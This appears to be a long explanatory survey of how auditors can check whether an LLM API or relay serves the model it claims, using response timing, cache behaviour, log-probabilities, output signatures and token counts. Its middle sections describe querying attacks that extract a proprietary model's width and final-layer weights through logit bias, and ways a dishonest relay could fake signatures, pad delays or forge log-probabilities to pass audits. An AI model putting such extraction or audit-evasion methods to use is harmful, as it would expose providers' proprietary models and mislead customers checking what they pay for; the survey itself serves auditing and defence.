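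Quantization changes a model's number format, which changes its speed but not its architecture. In the worked example, storing the weights in 8 bits halves the data to 14 GB and the reading time to about 4.7 milliseconds. Timing may be more useful for detecting quantization than for detecting other substitutions within an architecture, since providers want a quantized copy to answer like the original. But a faster graphics card or a smaller model would also reduce the time. The fitted slope in the runtime formula combines the effects of numerical precision, hardware and software, so an auditor who calibrated it on full-precision models could mistake a quantized model for one with fewer layers.

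Finally, checkpoints can write answers of different lengths, so their total times can differ even if they generate each token at the same speed. *Time Will Tell* (2024) describes attacks that use response time to infer how many tokens a model generated, and from that something about the user's input. An auditor can remove the effect of length by dividing the total time by the number of tokens. Total time adds information mainly when the provider hides part of the output, such as the reasoning a model generates before its answer.

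### The two Qwen3-14B models

The traffic benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues includes two models with the same architecture, Qwen3-14B-Base and MegaScience-Qwen3-14B, the second of which has further training in scientific reasoning. Choosing among ten models, the classifier correctly identified 100% of the traffic from the first and 96.7% from the second. So an observer who sees only encrypted traffic can sometimes distinguish two checkpoints of one architecture very well.

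This result does not show that timing can separate models with the same architecture, because the classifier used all 168 traffic features and many of them reflect the text. The server sent each piece of text as a separate message. Pouryousef and colleagues attribute the result to changes in how the model responds after further training.

They also estimated how much each type of feature reveals about the model. Identifying one of ten equally likely models takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits of information. The number of bytes in each burst of the response carried 3.02 bits, and a classifier using only this feature type was right 86.9% of the time. The gaps between response packets carried 1.68 bits, and a classifier using only those was right 59.4% of the time.

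Their main analysis gives the accuracy of timing features only across all ten models (66.5%), not for the two Qwen models alone. A classifier that identified the other eight perfectly and guessed between these two would score 90%. An accuracy of 66.5% is therefore consistent with timing features that cannot distinguish the two at all, or with ones that distinguish them easily but confuse other models.

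If the serving software repeated the model's name in every message, differences in name length could also have helped an observer distinguish the models, even if they were identical copies of one checkpoint.

A small experiment could show whether timing alone separates such a pair:

1. Run both checkpoints on the same graphics card, with the same software and number format, without speculative decoding, and under names of equal length. Send one request at a time.
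2. Force both models to produce the same tokens. The software can run the full computation at each step, ignore the model's choice and insert the next token of a fixed text.
3. Record the time of each token on the server, and alternate between the checkpoints so that changes in the card's temperature affect both equally.
4. Train a classifier on the gaps between tokens alone, and test it on new recordings.
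5. As a control, load one of the checkpoints twice under two labels and repeat the procedure. If the classifier does better than 50% here, something in the setup is giving the labels away.

The experiment would not need much data. When Alhazbi and colleagues ran the client and the model on the same machine, the standard deviation of the gaps between tokens was at most 1.2 milliseconds. At that noise level, if the gaps are independent, about 1,800 gaps from each checkpoint, or nine 200-token answers, would be enough to detect a difference of 0.1 milliseconds at z = 2.5.

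If the classifier does no better on the real pair than on the control, the argument holds for that architecture, at least down to differences of that size. If it does clearly better, the weights affect speed, and the researchers should repeat the test on a second card of the same type to see whether the difference is larger than the variation between chips. They could then let each model write its own answers to see how much of the timing signal comes from the text.

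## What a relay does to timing measurements

An auditor who times requests through a relay measures the relay as well as the model. The measured time runs from sending the request to receiving the answer, so it is affected by the relay's queues, its failed attempts and the way it packages the text. A relay can therefore make a model look faster or slower than it is, even if it doesn't change the text.

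### The path of a request

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20 relays, explains that a relay decrypts the client's request and sends it to the provider over a separate connection. The client therefore receives only the relay's packets. This is a problem for traffic fingerprints like the one Pouryousef and colleagues built, because its strongest features described bursts of packets, which the relay's software can reshape.

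A typical request goes through these steps:

1. **The relay checks the account.** According to OpenRouter's *Latency and Performance*, the company runs extra database checks when a customer's balance falls to single-digit dollars. Requests can also be slower for the first minute or two in a new region. An auditor with a nearly empty test account may therefore record delays that ordinary customers don't have.
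2. **It chooses a provider.** By default, OpenRouter favours cheap hosts, weighting each by the inverse square of its price, and tries hosts with a significant outage in the last 30 seconds last. A host that charges $1 per million tokens is nine times as likely to get the first try as one that charges $3.
3. **The request waits**, sometimes in the relay's queue and then again in the provider's.
4. **If an attempt fails, the relay retries.** LiteLLM's *Router*, gateway software that companies can run themselves, can wait longer after each failure or switch to another deployment. The client just sees one slow answer.
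5. **The provider or the relay may reuse earlier work.** The provider may have the beginning of the prompt in its cache, and a relay can return a stored answer without calling any model.
6. **The relay repackages the answer.** WSO2's *Real-time AI streaming* describes a gateway that normally forwards each chunk as it arrives. If a single policy on the route needs the complete text, the gateway holds the whole answer and sends it in one piece. Some safety filters hold back only the beginning. argo-proxy, another relay program, has a "pseudo stream" mode that collects the complete answer and then imitates streaming.

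These steps add several terms to the latency formula given earlier. For an answer of n tokens, the client measures roughly

total time ≈ network delays + relay checks and queue + failed attempts and pauses + provider queue + prompt processing + n × time per token + repackaging

Only prompt-processing time and time per token depend directly on the model. If one relay forwards to another, most of the other delays occur twice.

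Ordinary load balancing can also look like mixed routing. Suppose only the $1 host and the $3 host serve a model. About one request in ten goes to the $3 host, and if that host is much faster, the response times fall into two groups. A relay that secretly sent a tenth of its requests to a smaller model could produce the same pattern.

### A worked example

In this invented example, model A generates a token every 20 milliseconds and model B every 35, and each writes a 200-token answer. Everything else, such as the network and prompt processing, adds a constant 0.5 seconds.

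| Setup | Measurement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct streaming | Gap between tokens | 20 ms | 35 ms |
| Relay that buffers the answer | Gap between tokens | about 0 ms | about 0 ms |
| Relay that buffers the answer | Total time | 4.5 s | 7.5 s |
| Same relay, model B on hardware 1.75 times as fast | Total time | 4.5 s | 4.5 s |

Buffering hides the gaps between tokens, but an auditor can still estimate the time per token by comparing the total times for answers of different lengths. Model A takes 2.5 seconds for 100 tokens and 10.5 seconds for 500. Dividing the extra 8 seconds by the extra 400 tokens again gives 20 milliseconds per token.

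This estimate is accurate only if the other delays stay constant. If the relay spends 6 seconds on failed attempts before the longer answer, the total becomes 16.5 seconds and the estimate becomes 14 ÷ 400 = 35 milliseconds, which is model B's speed. Repeating the measurement and taking medians would usually remove the effect of an occasional retry.

If faster hardware lets model B also run at 20 milliseconds per token, the two models take the same total time at every answer length, so taking more measurements doesn't help tell them apart. An auditor who expected 35 milliseconds might accuse an honest provider of serving model A. A dishonest relay could make model A look like model B by pausing for 15 milliseconds after each token.

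### One model name at many speeds

Real hosts differ by much more than the factor of 1.75 in the example. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern* lists 20 providers of the same open-weight OpenAI model. Cerebras generates 1,851 tokens per second and CoreWeave 33, a 56-fold difference (about 0.5 and 30 milliseconds per token). DeepInfra sells two versions, at 45 and 180 tokens per second.

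*HARISSA* found that Qwen 3.5 27B took only about six times as long per token as Qwen 3.5 2B on a single graphics card. The choice of host can thus affect speed more than a tenfold difference in model size does. An auditor who knows only the model name and the speed can tell little about which model is running.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (May 2026) used data from the last quarter of 2025 and found the same kind of variation across open-weight models sold through many hosts. Most listed prices for popular models were within 5% of the developer's, but speed and time to first token varied much more. The developer's endpoint was not always the fastest. For about one million requests to DeepSeek-V3.2, choosing among hosts gave an average speed about 90% higher than calling the developer directly.

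These results warrant some caution because several of the researchers work for the company that runs the service they measured. They also did not publish response-time percentiles for each host, so an outsider can't calculate how much any two hosts' response times overlap. The 90% figure comes from observed traffic, not a randomised test.

Several models also had a shorter time to first token in the last week of data collection than in their first week on the service, probably because providers improved their setups after launch.

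### GateScope: answers first, latency as support

In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial gateways with GateScope, a tool that examines answers, long conversations, billing and latency. They relied on the answers to check whether a gateway served the model it named.

They wrote 55 questions on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, recent events and geography. Each prompt asks the model to list its reasoning steps and final answer in a fixed format. The software records features such as whether the answer is correct and the number and length of the steps. The team collected answers from 24 models through the developers' own APIs and trained a separate classifier to recognise each model. The average F1 score on held-out answers was 0.968. None of the classifiers mistook any of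 five models missing from the training data for the model it was trained to recognise.

The classifier attributed between 46.9% and 95.3% of the gateways' GPT-4o answers to GPT-4o, compared with 98.2% on OpenAI's endpoint. For GPT-5, the gateways' shares ranged from 13.1% to 97.1%, compared with 97.1% on OpenAI's endpoint. Each share comes from 275 answers. If those answers were independent, sampling noise would move a share near 50% by only about six percentage points either way, so it doesn't explain the lowest results. Those gateways' answers differ from the official ones, but these results don't establish the cause.

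Lin and colleagues also timed repeated requests and calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. They reasoned that switching between models should make response times more variable or split them into two groups. But they treated latency only as a supporting signal, because load, routing and the network can have the same effect. Their own setup illustrates this problem, since they measured from a single location, and their software allowed up to 15 retries per request and included failed attempts and pauses in the recorded time.

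A more serious problem with the published latency figures is that, in the GPT-4o table, each gateway's fastest and slowest times for a type of question are almost exactly the same multiple of OpenAI's. On mathematics, one gateway's minimum and maximum are both 0.50 times OpenAI's, and another's are both 2.24 times. The extended results show the same pattern in the medians and the 90th and 99th percentiles.

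Independent measurements would not produce this pattern. The slowest of many requests usually reflects an accident, such as a long queue or a failed attempt, and there is no reason for that delay to scale by the same factor as the fastest request. Multiplying the official figures by a constant would produce exactly this pattern, so these latency numbers are not usable as evidence about any gateway. The classification shares show no such pattern, but the problem is a good reason to replicate them independently too.

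### Prompt caches that customers share through a relay

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li et al., 2025) found that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared prompt caches among all their customers. Most providers have since separated caches by account or organisation. A relay can undo that separation if it sends all its customers' requests through its own account, because the provider treats those customers as one.

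*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested whether two accounts share a provider's cache when they go through OpenRouter, using one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. One account sent a random prompt of 4,096 tokens, and a second account then sent a prompt that shared the first 95% of it. The test found no sign of a shared cache when both accounts went directly to the provider. Through OpenRouter's default setup, the second account reused the first one's cached text at all three providers, though in only 4.8% of requests at OpenAI. The sharing disappeared when each account supplied its own provider key.

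A larger study, *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026), confirmed the problem. It tested 28 heavily used proprietary models on OpenRouter in the summer of 2026 and found cache reads across accounts for 12 of them. Tests on another 11 were inconclusive. The study also ran five open-source gateways. None tied a customer to a particular upstream account by default, and three reselected the account for every request.

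An auditor who sends the same long prompt more than once through a gateway that keeps switching accounts may hit the cache on one request and miss it on the next. If the prompt is a published test that other customers also send, even the auditor's first request may be fast, while the same request to the official endpoint is slow. Short probes are safer because the minimum length for caching was at least 256 tokens on the routes that Sun and colleagues examined. Long probes should start with fresh random text, because a cache can only reuse a prompt from its beginning.

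Caching does not always have a clear effect on timing, either. At Fireworks, the average time to first token through OpenRouter fell from 0.43 to 0.39 seconds when the second account hit the first one's cache, a small difference that 250 pairs of requests were enough to detect. At Groq, with direct access and a single account, cache hits were slower than misses, at 0.77 against 0.46 seconds, even though Groq's own token counts confirmed the hits. The average for uncached prompts to GPT-4o mini ranged from 0.57 to 1.77 seconds across Fahey's test conditions. Sun and colleagues mostly used the cached-token counts that providers report instead of timing.

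### When a fast answer is still evidence

A relay can delay an answer but can't speed up the provider's hardware. A slow answer therefore has many possible explanations other than a substituted model, while an answer that is much too fast has only a few.

Suppose, for illustration, that the fastest known deployment of a proprietary model generates 80 tokens per second. If a relay returns a new 1,000-token answer in 3 seconds when that deployment would need 12.5, a smaller model is a plausible explanation. The auditor should measure the total time, because a relay that buffers the answer can deliver all the tokens almost at once whatever the model's speed. Several other explanations remain:

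- **Caching.** A stored answer takes almost no time. Random text at the start of the prompt makes a match very unlikely.
- **A faster service for the same model.** Anthropic sells a fast mode that generates up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second from the same Claude model. In the example, that would reduce 12.5 seconds to 5, which is still longer than 3.
- **Speculative decoding.** It speeds up predictable text most, so the auditor should ask for text that is hard to predict, such as a long list of unrelated words.
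- **Less reasoning.** A relay may request a lower reasoning effort from the genuine model.
- **New hardware.** The list of known deployments may be out of date.

New hardware is the hardest of these to exclude for open-weight models, because anyone can host them. On the Artificial Analysis list, Cerebras serves gpt-oss-120b at 1,851 tokens per second, and the next fastest provider, SambaNova, serves it at 710. An auditor who had not heard of Cerebras might have taken its speed as proof of a smaller model. The inference from speed to model size is stronger for proprietary models, because only the developer and a few cloud partners normally run them.

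A relay operator can delay answers to avoid detection, so normal speed doesn't show that the operator is honest. Some relays let auditors reduce the uncertainty. On OpenRouter, for example, customers can choose a provider and turn off fallbacks, which makes a comparison with direct access to that provider fairer, but they have to trust the relay to follow those instructions.

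## What log-probabilities and logits reveal about a model

Response times rarely distinguish two checkpoints of one architecture. Log-probabilities depend directly on the values of the weights, so they carry much more information per request. With enough of them, someone outside the company can work out a model's width, recognise a particular checkpoint, infer the number format of its logits and detect very small changes. These methods work only if the endpoint returns the model's true log-probabilities.

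### Why a model's outputs fill only a small part of the available space

In its last step, a model turns a list of d numbers, called the hidden vector h, into one logit for each token. The number d is the model's width. The model multiplies h by a table of weights W that has one row for each token in the vocabulary and d columns:

z = W · h

The list of logits z may have 100,000 entries, but only d numbers determine it, and d is usually a few thousand. The possible outputs therefore lie in a d-dimensional subspace of the 100,000-dimensional space, like a flat sheet in a room.

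Suppose a toy model has four tokens and a width of 2:

| Token | Row of W | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | h₁ |
| B | (0, 1) | h₂ |
| C | (1, 1) | h₁ + h₂ |
| D | (2, −1) | 2h₁ − h₂ |

A prompt that gives h = (1, 2) produces the logits (1, 2, 3, 0), and one that gives h = (3, 1) produces (3, 1, 4, 5). A third, with h = (−1, 3), produces (−1, 3, 2, −5), which is twice the first output minus the second. Every further output is also a combination of the first two. The number of independent outputs, called the rank, therefore stops rising at 2, which tells the caller the width without access to W or h.

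Rounding errors make every output of a real model look slightly independent of the others. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses singular values, which measure how much a set of outputs varies along each independent direction. For Pythia 1.4B, an open-weight model with a width of 2,048, the number of sizeable singular values rose with each new output until it reached 2,048, then stopped rising. The width estimate was exact or off by one for five of six open-weight models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, estimated at 757 instead of 768 because it effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

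An API returns log-probabilities and not logits, but the two differ only by a constant that is the same for every token:

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Subtracting each list's average from its entries removes the constant. The toy model's first output has log-probabilities of −2.44, −1.44, −0.44 and −3.44, which average −1.94. Subtracting that average gives −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and −1.5, the same result as subtracting the logits' average, 1.5, from the logits 1, 2, 3 and 0.

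### How researchers extracted full outputs in 2024

No major API returned values for the whole vocabulary in early 2024. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, and it let callers add a number, the logit bias, to the logits of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues combined the two features. They added a large bias B to four tokens, which pushed them into the top five next to R, the token that would normally come first. For each boosted token i,

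zᵢ − z_R = log pᵢ − log p_R − B

where the log-probabilities are the ones the API returns with the bias applied. The constant is the same for both tokens and cancels out. Repeating this for the next four tokens, and so on, takes about 25,000 requests to recover one complete output from a vocabulary of 100,000. Finding the width takes fewer, since slightly more than d tokens are enough.

With OpenAI's permission, the team recovered the widths of five of the company's models, and OpenAI confirmed all five. The older models ada and babbage had widths of 1,024 and 2,048, and the queries cost about $1 and $2. The queries for the two GPT-3.5 models cost $200 and $800, and OpenAI asked the team not to publish those widths. For another few dollars, the team also recovered the whole table W for ada and babbage, up to an unknown d × d transformation.

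Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the singular values drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They thought the true width was probably 4,096, a more common size, because corrupted outputs can only add dimensions. They then guessed that the model had about 7 billion parameters, as most known models of that width do. They acknowledge that this second step is much weaker, because mixture-of-experts models can have many more parameters for the same width.

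OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues informed them. According to Finlayson and colleagues, OpenAI began returning log-probabilities without the caller's bias applied, so boosting a token no longer revealed its log-probability. But the bias still influenced which token the model chose, so a caller could raise the bias on a token until the model picked it. The bias needed equals the gap between that token's log-probability and the top token's. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes this search as still possible on OpenAI's API.

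Extraction is still possible after the change, but it takes more requests. In the paper by Carlini and colleagues, the best method that uses no log-probabilities needs 3.7 requests per logit, compared with 0.25 for the original attack. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that rounding errors can even reveal the constant by which logits differ from log-probabilities, although they tested this only on small open models and open-source serving software.

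A provider can also hide a model's width by faking a larger one. Carlini and colleagues added extra columns to the last layer of GPT-2 Small and fed them random noise, which made the model appear to have a width of 1,024.

### Width depends on the architecture, but the subspace depends on the weights

Many models have the same width. For example, LLaMA 7B and Pythia 6.9B come from different developers, but both have a width of 4,096. A mismatched width is therefore good evidence against a provider's claim, but a matching width is only weak evidence for it. Like response time, width cannot distinguish two checkpoints of the same architecture.

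The subspace itself can distinguish two models of the same width. Suppose a second toy model also has a width of 2, but its rows for C and D are (1, −1) and (1, 1). A hidden vector of (1, 2) now gives the logits (1, 2, −1, 3). In the first model, the logit of C is always the sum of the logits of A and B, which would be 3 here. The first model could never produce this output, so this one complete output rules it out.

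Finlayson and colleagues tested this idea on Pythia 70M, a small model whose developers published many checkpoints from its training. They took one output from the checkpoint at step 120,000 and measured its distance from the subspaces of other checkpoints. The distance was smaller for checkpoints from nearby training steps, but the output fitted only the subspace of the checkpoint that produced it. It also didn't fit the subspace of a larger model or of a model trained on a cleaned version of the same data. An auditor doesn't need W for this test, because d outputs from a trusted reference define the same subspace. The auditor could therefore compare two proprietary endpoints if both returned complete outputs.

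The subspace also helps explain a change at an endpoint. If the outputs change but stay in the same subspace, the provider may have changed a hidden system prompt or trained the model further without changing W. If the subspace changes, W has changed. A text-only test can detect either kind of change but is much less able to distinguish them.

A mismatch does not show that two models are unrelated, because a little further training moves the subspace, and someone who has copied a model could do this deliberately. A match is also weak evidence if someone may be cheating, because anyone who has collected d outputs from the genuine API can adjust a cheaper model's log-probabilities to lie in the right subspace. In the toy example, they would replace the logits of C and D with the values determined by the logits of A and B.

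### A signature that is expensive to forge

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a second constraint that is much harder to copy. Nearly all current models normalise the hidden vector to a fixed length just before multiplying it by W. The normalised vectors therefore lie on a sphere, which W stretches and rotates into an ellipse with many dimensions.

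If the first toy model normalised its hidden vectors to length 1, the logits of A and B would also have to satisfy A² + B² = 1, which restricts the outputs to an ellipse in the plane. The output (0.6, 0.8, 1.4, 0.4) meets every condition. The output (1, 2, 3, 0) lies in the plane but not on the ellipse, because 1² + 2² = 5.

The team generated outputs from four open-weight models (Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss) and moved each output into the subspaces of the other models, which copies those models' simpler signature. Each output was still closest to the ellipse of the model that produced it, by several orders of magnitude. The test also distinguished the final Olmo 2 checkpoint from the previous one. It works on the output for a single token and doesn't need the prompt or most of the weights.

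To forge the signature by any known method, an attacker first has to find the ellipse. An ellipse in d dimensions has about d²/2 unknown coefficients, and each output supplies one equation. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost at OpenAI's prices of September 2025:

| Model | Width | Outputs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | at most about 4,650 | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
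| Llama 3 70B, at GPT-4 Turbo prices | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

The attacker then has to solve for the coefficients, and the time this takes grows with the sixth power of the width, so doubling the width makes it take 64 times as long. The team solved cases of up to 256 dimensions on 64 processors and extrapolated that a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years, though they advise caution about this estimate. They call the signature "forgery-resistant" rather than unforgeable because they have no proof that a faster method doesn't exist.

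An auditor would have trouble using the ellipse. The API has to return log-probabilities for at least d tokens, and the auditor needs the weights of the model's final layers. If the model is open-weight, a cheating provider has those weights too and can also compute points on the ellipse. If it is proprietary, an auditor without the developer's help would have to do as much work as a forger to find the ellipse. The team suggests that developers could give their ellipses to a trusted third party, which could then settle disputes over whether a model produced a particular output. This would be more useful to a court than to a customer who wants to check a relay today.

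Even if a verifier knows the ellipse, a match probably wouldn't rule out a quantized copy of the model, because providers usually don't quantize the last layer. Someone could also fake a match by saving genuine outputs and arranging them in an order that spells out the text they want.

A later signature needs only the order of the tokens, not their probabilities. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) show that each model can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible rankings. After one training step, Pythia 70M could no longer produce any of the 100 full rankings they had taken from it. They also proved that finding weights that reproduce a given set of rankings is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known or expected. This is a worst-case result, and they say the difficulty of typical cases is unknown.

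Access is again the obstacle. To distinguish Olmo 3 8B from its instruction-trained version, the team needed the top 2,481 tokens in order, but no provider surveyed by Cai and colleagues returned more than 20. If an API lets callers ban tokens, a caller could recover the ranking by repeatedly banning the returned token and asking again, but this would take about 2,500 requests per ranking.

### Inferring the number format from 20 log-probabilities

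*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, ICLR 2026) shows how to infer from 20 log-probabilities which number format a server uses for a model's logits: FP32 (32 bits), BF16 or FP16 (16 bits each), or FP8 (8 bits). A format with fewer bits can store fewer values, so its logits lie on a coarser grid.

Suppose a number format could store only multiples of 0.25, and the three tokens in a vocabulary had logits of 3.25, 2.5 and 1. Their log-probabilities would be about −0.456, −1.206 and −2.706. These are not multiples of 0.25, but the gaps between them are 0.75 and 1.5, which are. The gaps match those between the logits because normalization subtracts the same constant from every logit.

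Real formats have grids that become coarser as numbers get larger, so the gaps alone aren't enough and the method has to find the constant. For BF16 it works as follows:

1. List all the values the format can store, at most 65,536 of them.
2. Assume that each in turn is the first token's logit, which gives one candidate for the constant.
3. Add each candidate to the other 19 log-probabilities, allowing for small rounding errors, and discard it if any result falls off the grid.
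4. If a candidate survives, conclude that the logits were in BF16 or a coarser format.

Testing the coarsest formats first identifies the right one. A BF16 number has roughly a 1 in 32 chance of also fitting the coarsest FP8 format, so 20 of them would almost never all fit by chance. The two common versions of FP8 are more similar to each other and harder to tell apart.

Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used FP32 logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16. If an endpoint claimed to serve GPT-4o but its log-probabilities fitted an FP8 grid, something would be wrong with the claim or the serving setup. But many models share a format, and the result describes only the logits. A server can store most of its weights in 4 bits and still compute the last layer in 16, so the method is less useful for catching quantized copies. Adding a little random noise to the log-probabilities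 would also defeat it.

### Detecting changes from a single token

The most practical of these methods asks for much less. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the one-letter prompt "x", request a single token, and record the log-probabilities of the top candidates. These values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, because the other requests in a batch and the choice of graphics card slightly affect the arithmetic. The method therefore compares averages. If aᵢ is token i's average log-probability in the first set of samples, bᵢ its average in the second, and n the number of tokens seen, the difference between the sets is

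S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

When a token drops out of the top candidates, the method assigns it the lowest value returned in that sample.

To judge whether S is large, a permutation test pools both sets, splits the pool at random many times, and counts how often a split gives a difference at least as large as S. If this almost never happens, the two sets probably came from different distributions.

To measure sensitivity, the team made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained some for 1 to 512 more steps, removed weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. Each test compared ten samples from the original with ten from the altered version. The team also ran this comparison with two methods that use only the text of the answers.

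| Method | AUROC | Cost of sampling hourly for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Statistical comparison of the answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The confidence intervals of the first two methods overlap, so the evidence that they differ in overall accuracy is weak, but their costs differ about 2,000-fold. Tracking was also much better at detecting very small changes. It reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions were reliable only once one in 16 was removed, and the comparison of answers only once one in two was. Tracking could often detect a single step of ordinary further training. All three methods were poor at detecting LoRA, a form of training that uses less compute and changed the weights far less per step.

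The team then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. To limit false alarms, they counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Thirty-four of the changes involved open-weight models, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

They could not confirm what had happened in any of these cases. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. At one endpoint the decoded tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, which probably reflects a superficial change in the tokenizer. The method also detects new hardware or serving software as a change, so an alarm is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove substitution. Comparing a suspect endpoint with a local copy of the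 model has the same problem, since an honest provider's different hardware could produce a significant difference.

### Where an auditor can use log-probabilities

The first limitation is that most endpoints don't return log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues tried every endpoint on OpenRouter and got them from 164 of the 710 that responded, or 23%. In September 2025 OpenAI also began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which makes each sample more expensive. OpenAI's own API still allowed one.

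Access to log-probabilities has become less reliable in newer proprietary models. Users complained in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* that the feature had disappeared from Gemini 2.5 without an announcement. J_Kvt later asked on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, why it had stopped working, and learned that Google no longer returns log-probabilities for its 3.X models, by design.

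OpenAI's support for log-probabilities varies by model. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, from March 2026, a user reported that GPT-5.1 returned the top five candidate tokens, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 gave server errors when asked for more than one. Another user later got 20 from GPT-5.4 but an error from GPT-5.4-mini. OpenAI's API reference page, *Create chat completion*, warns that support for parameters differs between models. It also lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, two of the models researchers used to develop these methods.

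A relay adds a second problem, because it can delete or replace the log-probabilities in a response. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which proposes a test for auditing relays, rules out methods that need the reference model's token probabilities. A relay could also store the genuine answer to a well-known probe such as "x" and return it every time. Chauvin and colleagues found that the choice of prompt hardly affected accuracy, so the auditor can vary the prompts, but each new prompt requires new reference samples.

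Comparing reported log-probabilities with sampled output makes them harder to fabricate. If an endpoint reports a 60% probability for a token, it should return that token in about 60% of repeated requests at a temperature of 1. With 200 requests, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. A relay that attaches stored log-probabilities to a cheaper model's text would often fail this check. An honest provider that cuts off unlikely tokens or penalises repetition could also fail, so the auditor should run the check on a trusted endpoint first.

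Log-probabilities are especially useful for detecting mixed routing, if the relay passes them on unaltered. Repeated requests with the same prompt should give similar values. If a tenth of the requests go to another model, about a tenth of the values should form a separate cluster, and the auditor can see which requests they came from. Clusters can also appear when every request goes to the same model. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API gave different results for identical requests, and suggested that different machines were responsible. Differences between machines should usually be much smaller than differences between models, but the effect of light retraining may be hard to distinguish from that of a different graphics card.

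## Token counts and other fields an API reports

Besides the text, an API response usually contains a model name and the number of billed tokens. Collecting these fields costs almost nothing and doesn't require log-probabilities, which most endpoints don't return. But the provider sets the fields, and any relay between the provider and the customer can change them.

### The model name, the system fingerprint and error messages

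OpenAI's API reference page *Chat* defines the model field as the model used for the completion. The field is useful when it contradicts the advertised name. In February 2026, a user of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex turned on logging after noticing that the model had become slower. The log, posted in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), showed "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" in the model field. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* confirms that the company reroutes some requests. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that classifiers look for signs of suspicious cyber activity and send high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, a less cyber-capable model.

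Honest providers can answer with a different model from the one the customer requested. For example, Anthropic lets customers choose to have requests declined by its safety classifiers retried on another Claude model. The UK AI Security Institute's testing software records which model produced each answer, according to its *Fallbacks* page. An auditor who doesn't check this could mistake a documented fallback for an undisclosed substitution.

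A model name that matches the request is much weaker evidence, because a dishonest relay only has to copy the requested name into the response.

The system fingerprint is a short string that represents the backend configuration, according to OpenAI. Callers can use it to notice backend changes that might make repeated answers differ. A new value doesn't show whether the weights, the software or the hardware changed. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated, and a relay can delete or fake it.

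Error messages sometimes contain a provider's own codes. OpenAI returns the code "cyber_policy" after temporarily revoking an organisation's access over suspicious cybersecurity activity. A relay that claimed to sell a Claude model but returned this code would probably be sending requests to OpenAI. Auditors shouldn't provoke this error, since they could lose their access. A relay can also rewrite any error before passing it on. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) uses error codes only to corroborate stronger evidence, such as token counts.

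### Why token counts carry information

Different tokenizers cut the same text into different numbers of tokens. The number of prompt tokens an endpoint reports therefore depends on its tokenizer. It also includes text that the caller didn't write, namely the chat template (the fixed markers around each message) and any hidden system prompt. Xi's argument amounts to

count(u) = H + T(u)

where T(u) is the number of tokens in the caller's text u, and H is the number that the endpoint adds. If two endpoints share a tokenizer, T(u) is the same for both and cancels out:

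count₁(u) − count₂(u) = H₁ − H₂

The difference between the two endpoints' counts is then the same for every text, assuming both report accurate counts, each adds the same text every time, and the added text never merges with the caller's text into one token.

In this invented example, an auditor sends three texts to a trusted reference and two suspect endpoints:

| Text | Reference | Endpoint A | Endpoint B |
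|---|---|---|---|
| One-line question in English | 18 | 43 | 43 |
| Paragraph in Chinese | 120 | 145 | 171 |
| Page of Python code | 210 | 235 | 222 |

Endpoint A always reports 25 more tokens than the reference. It probably uses the same tokenizer and adds 25 tokens of hidden text. Endpoint B reports 25, 51 and 12 more, which a fixed addition can't explain. If the auditor had sent only the English question, the two endpoints would have reported the same count.

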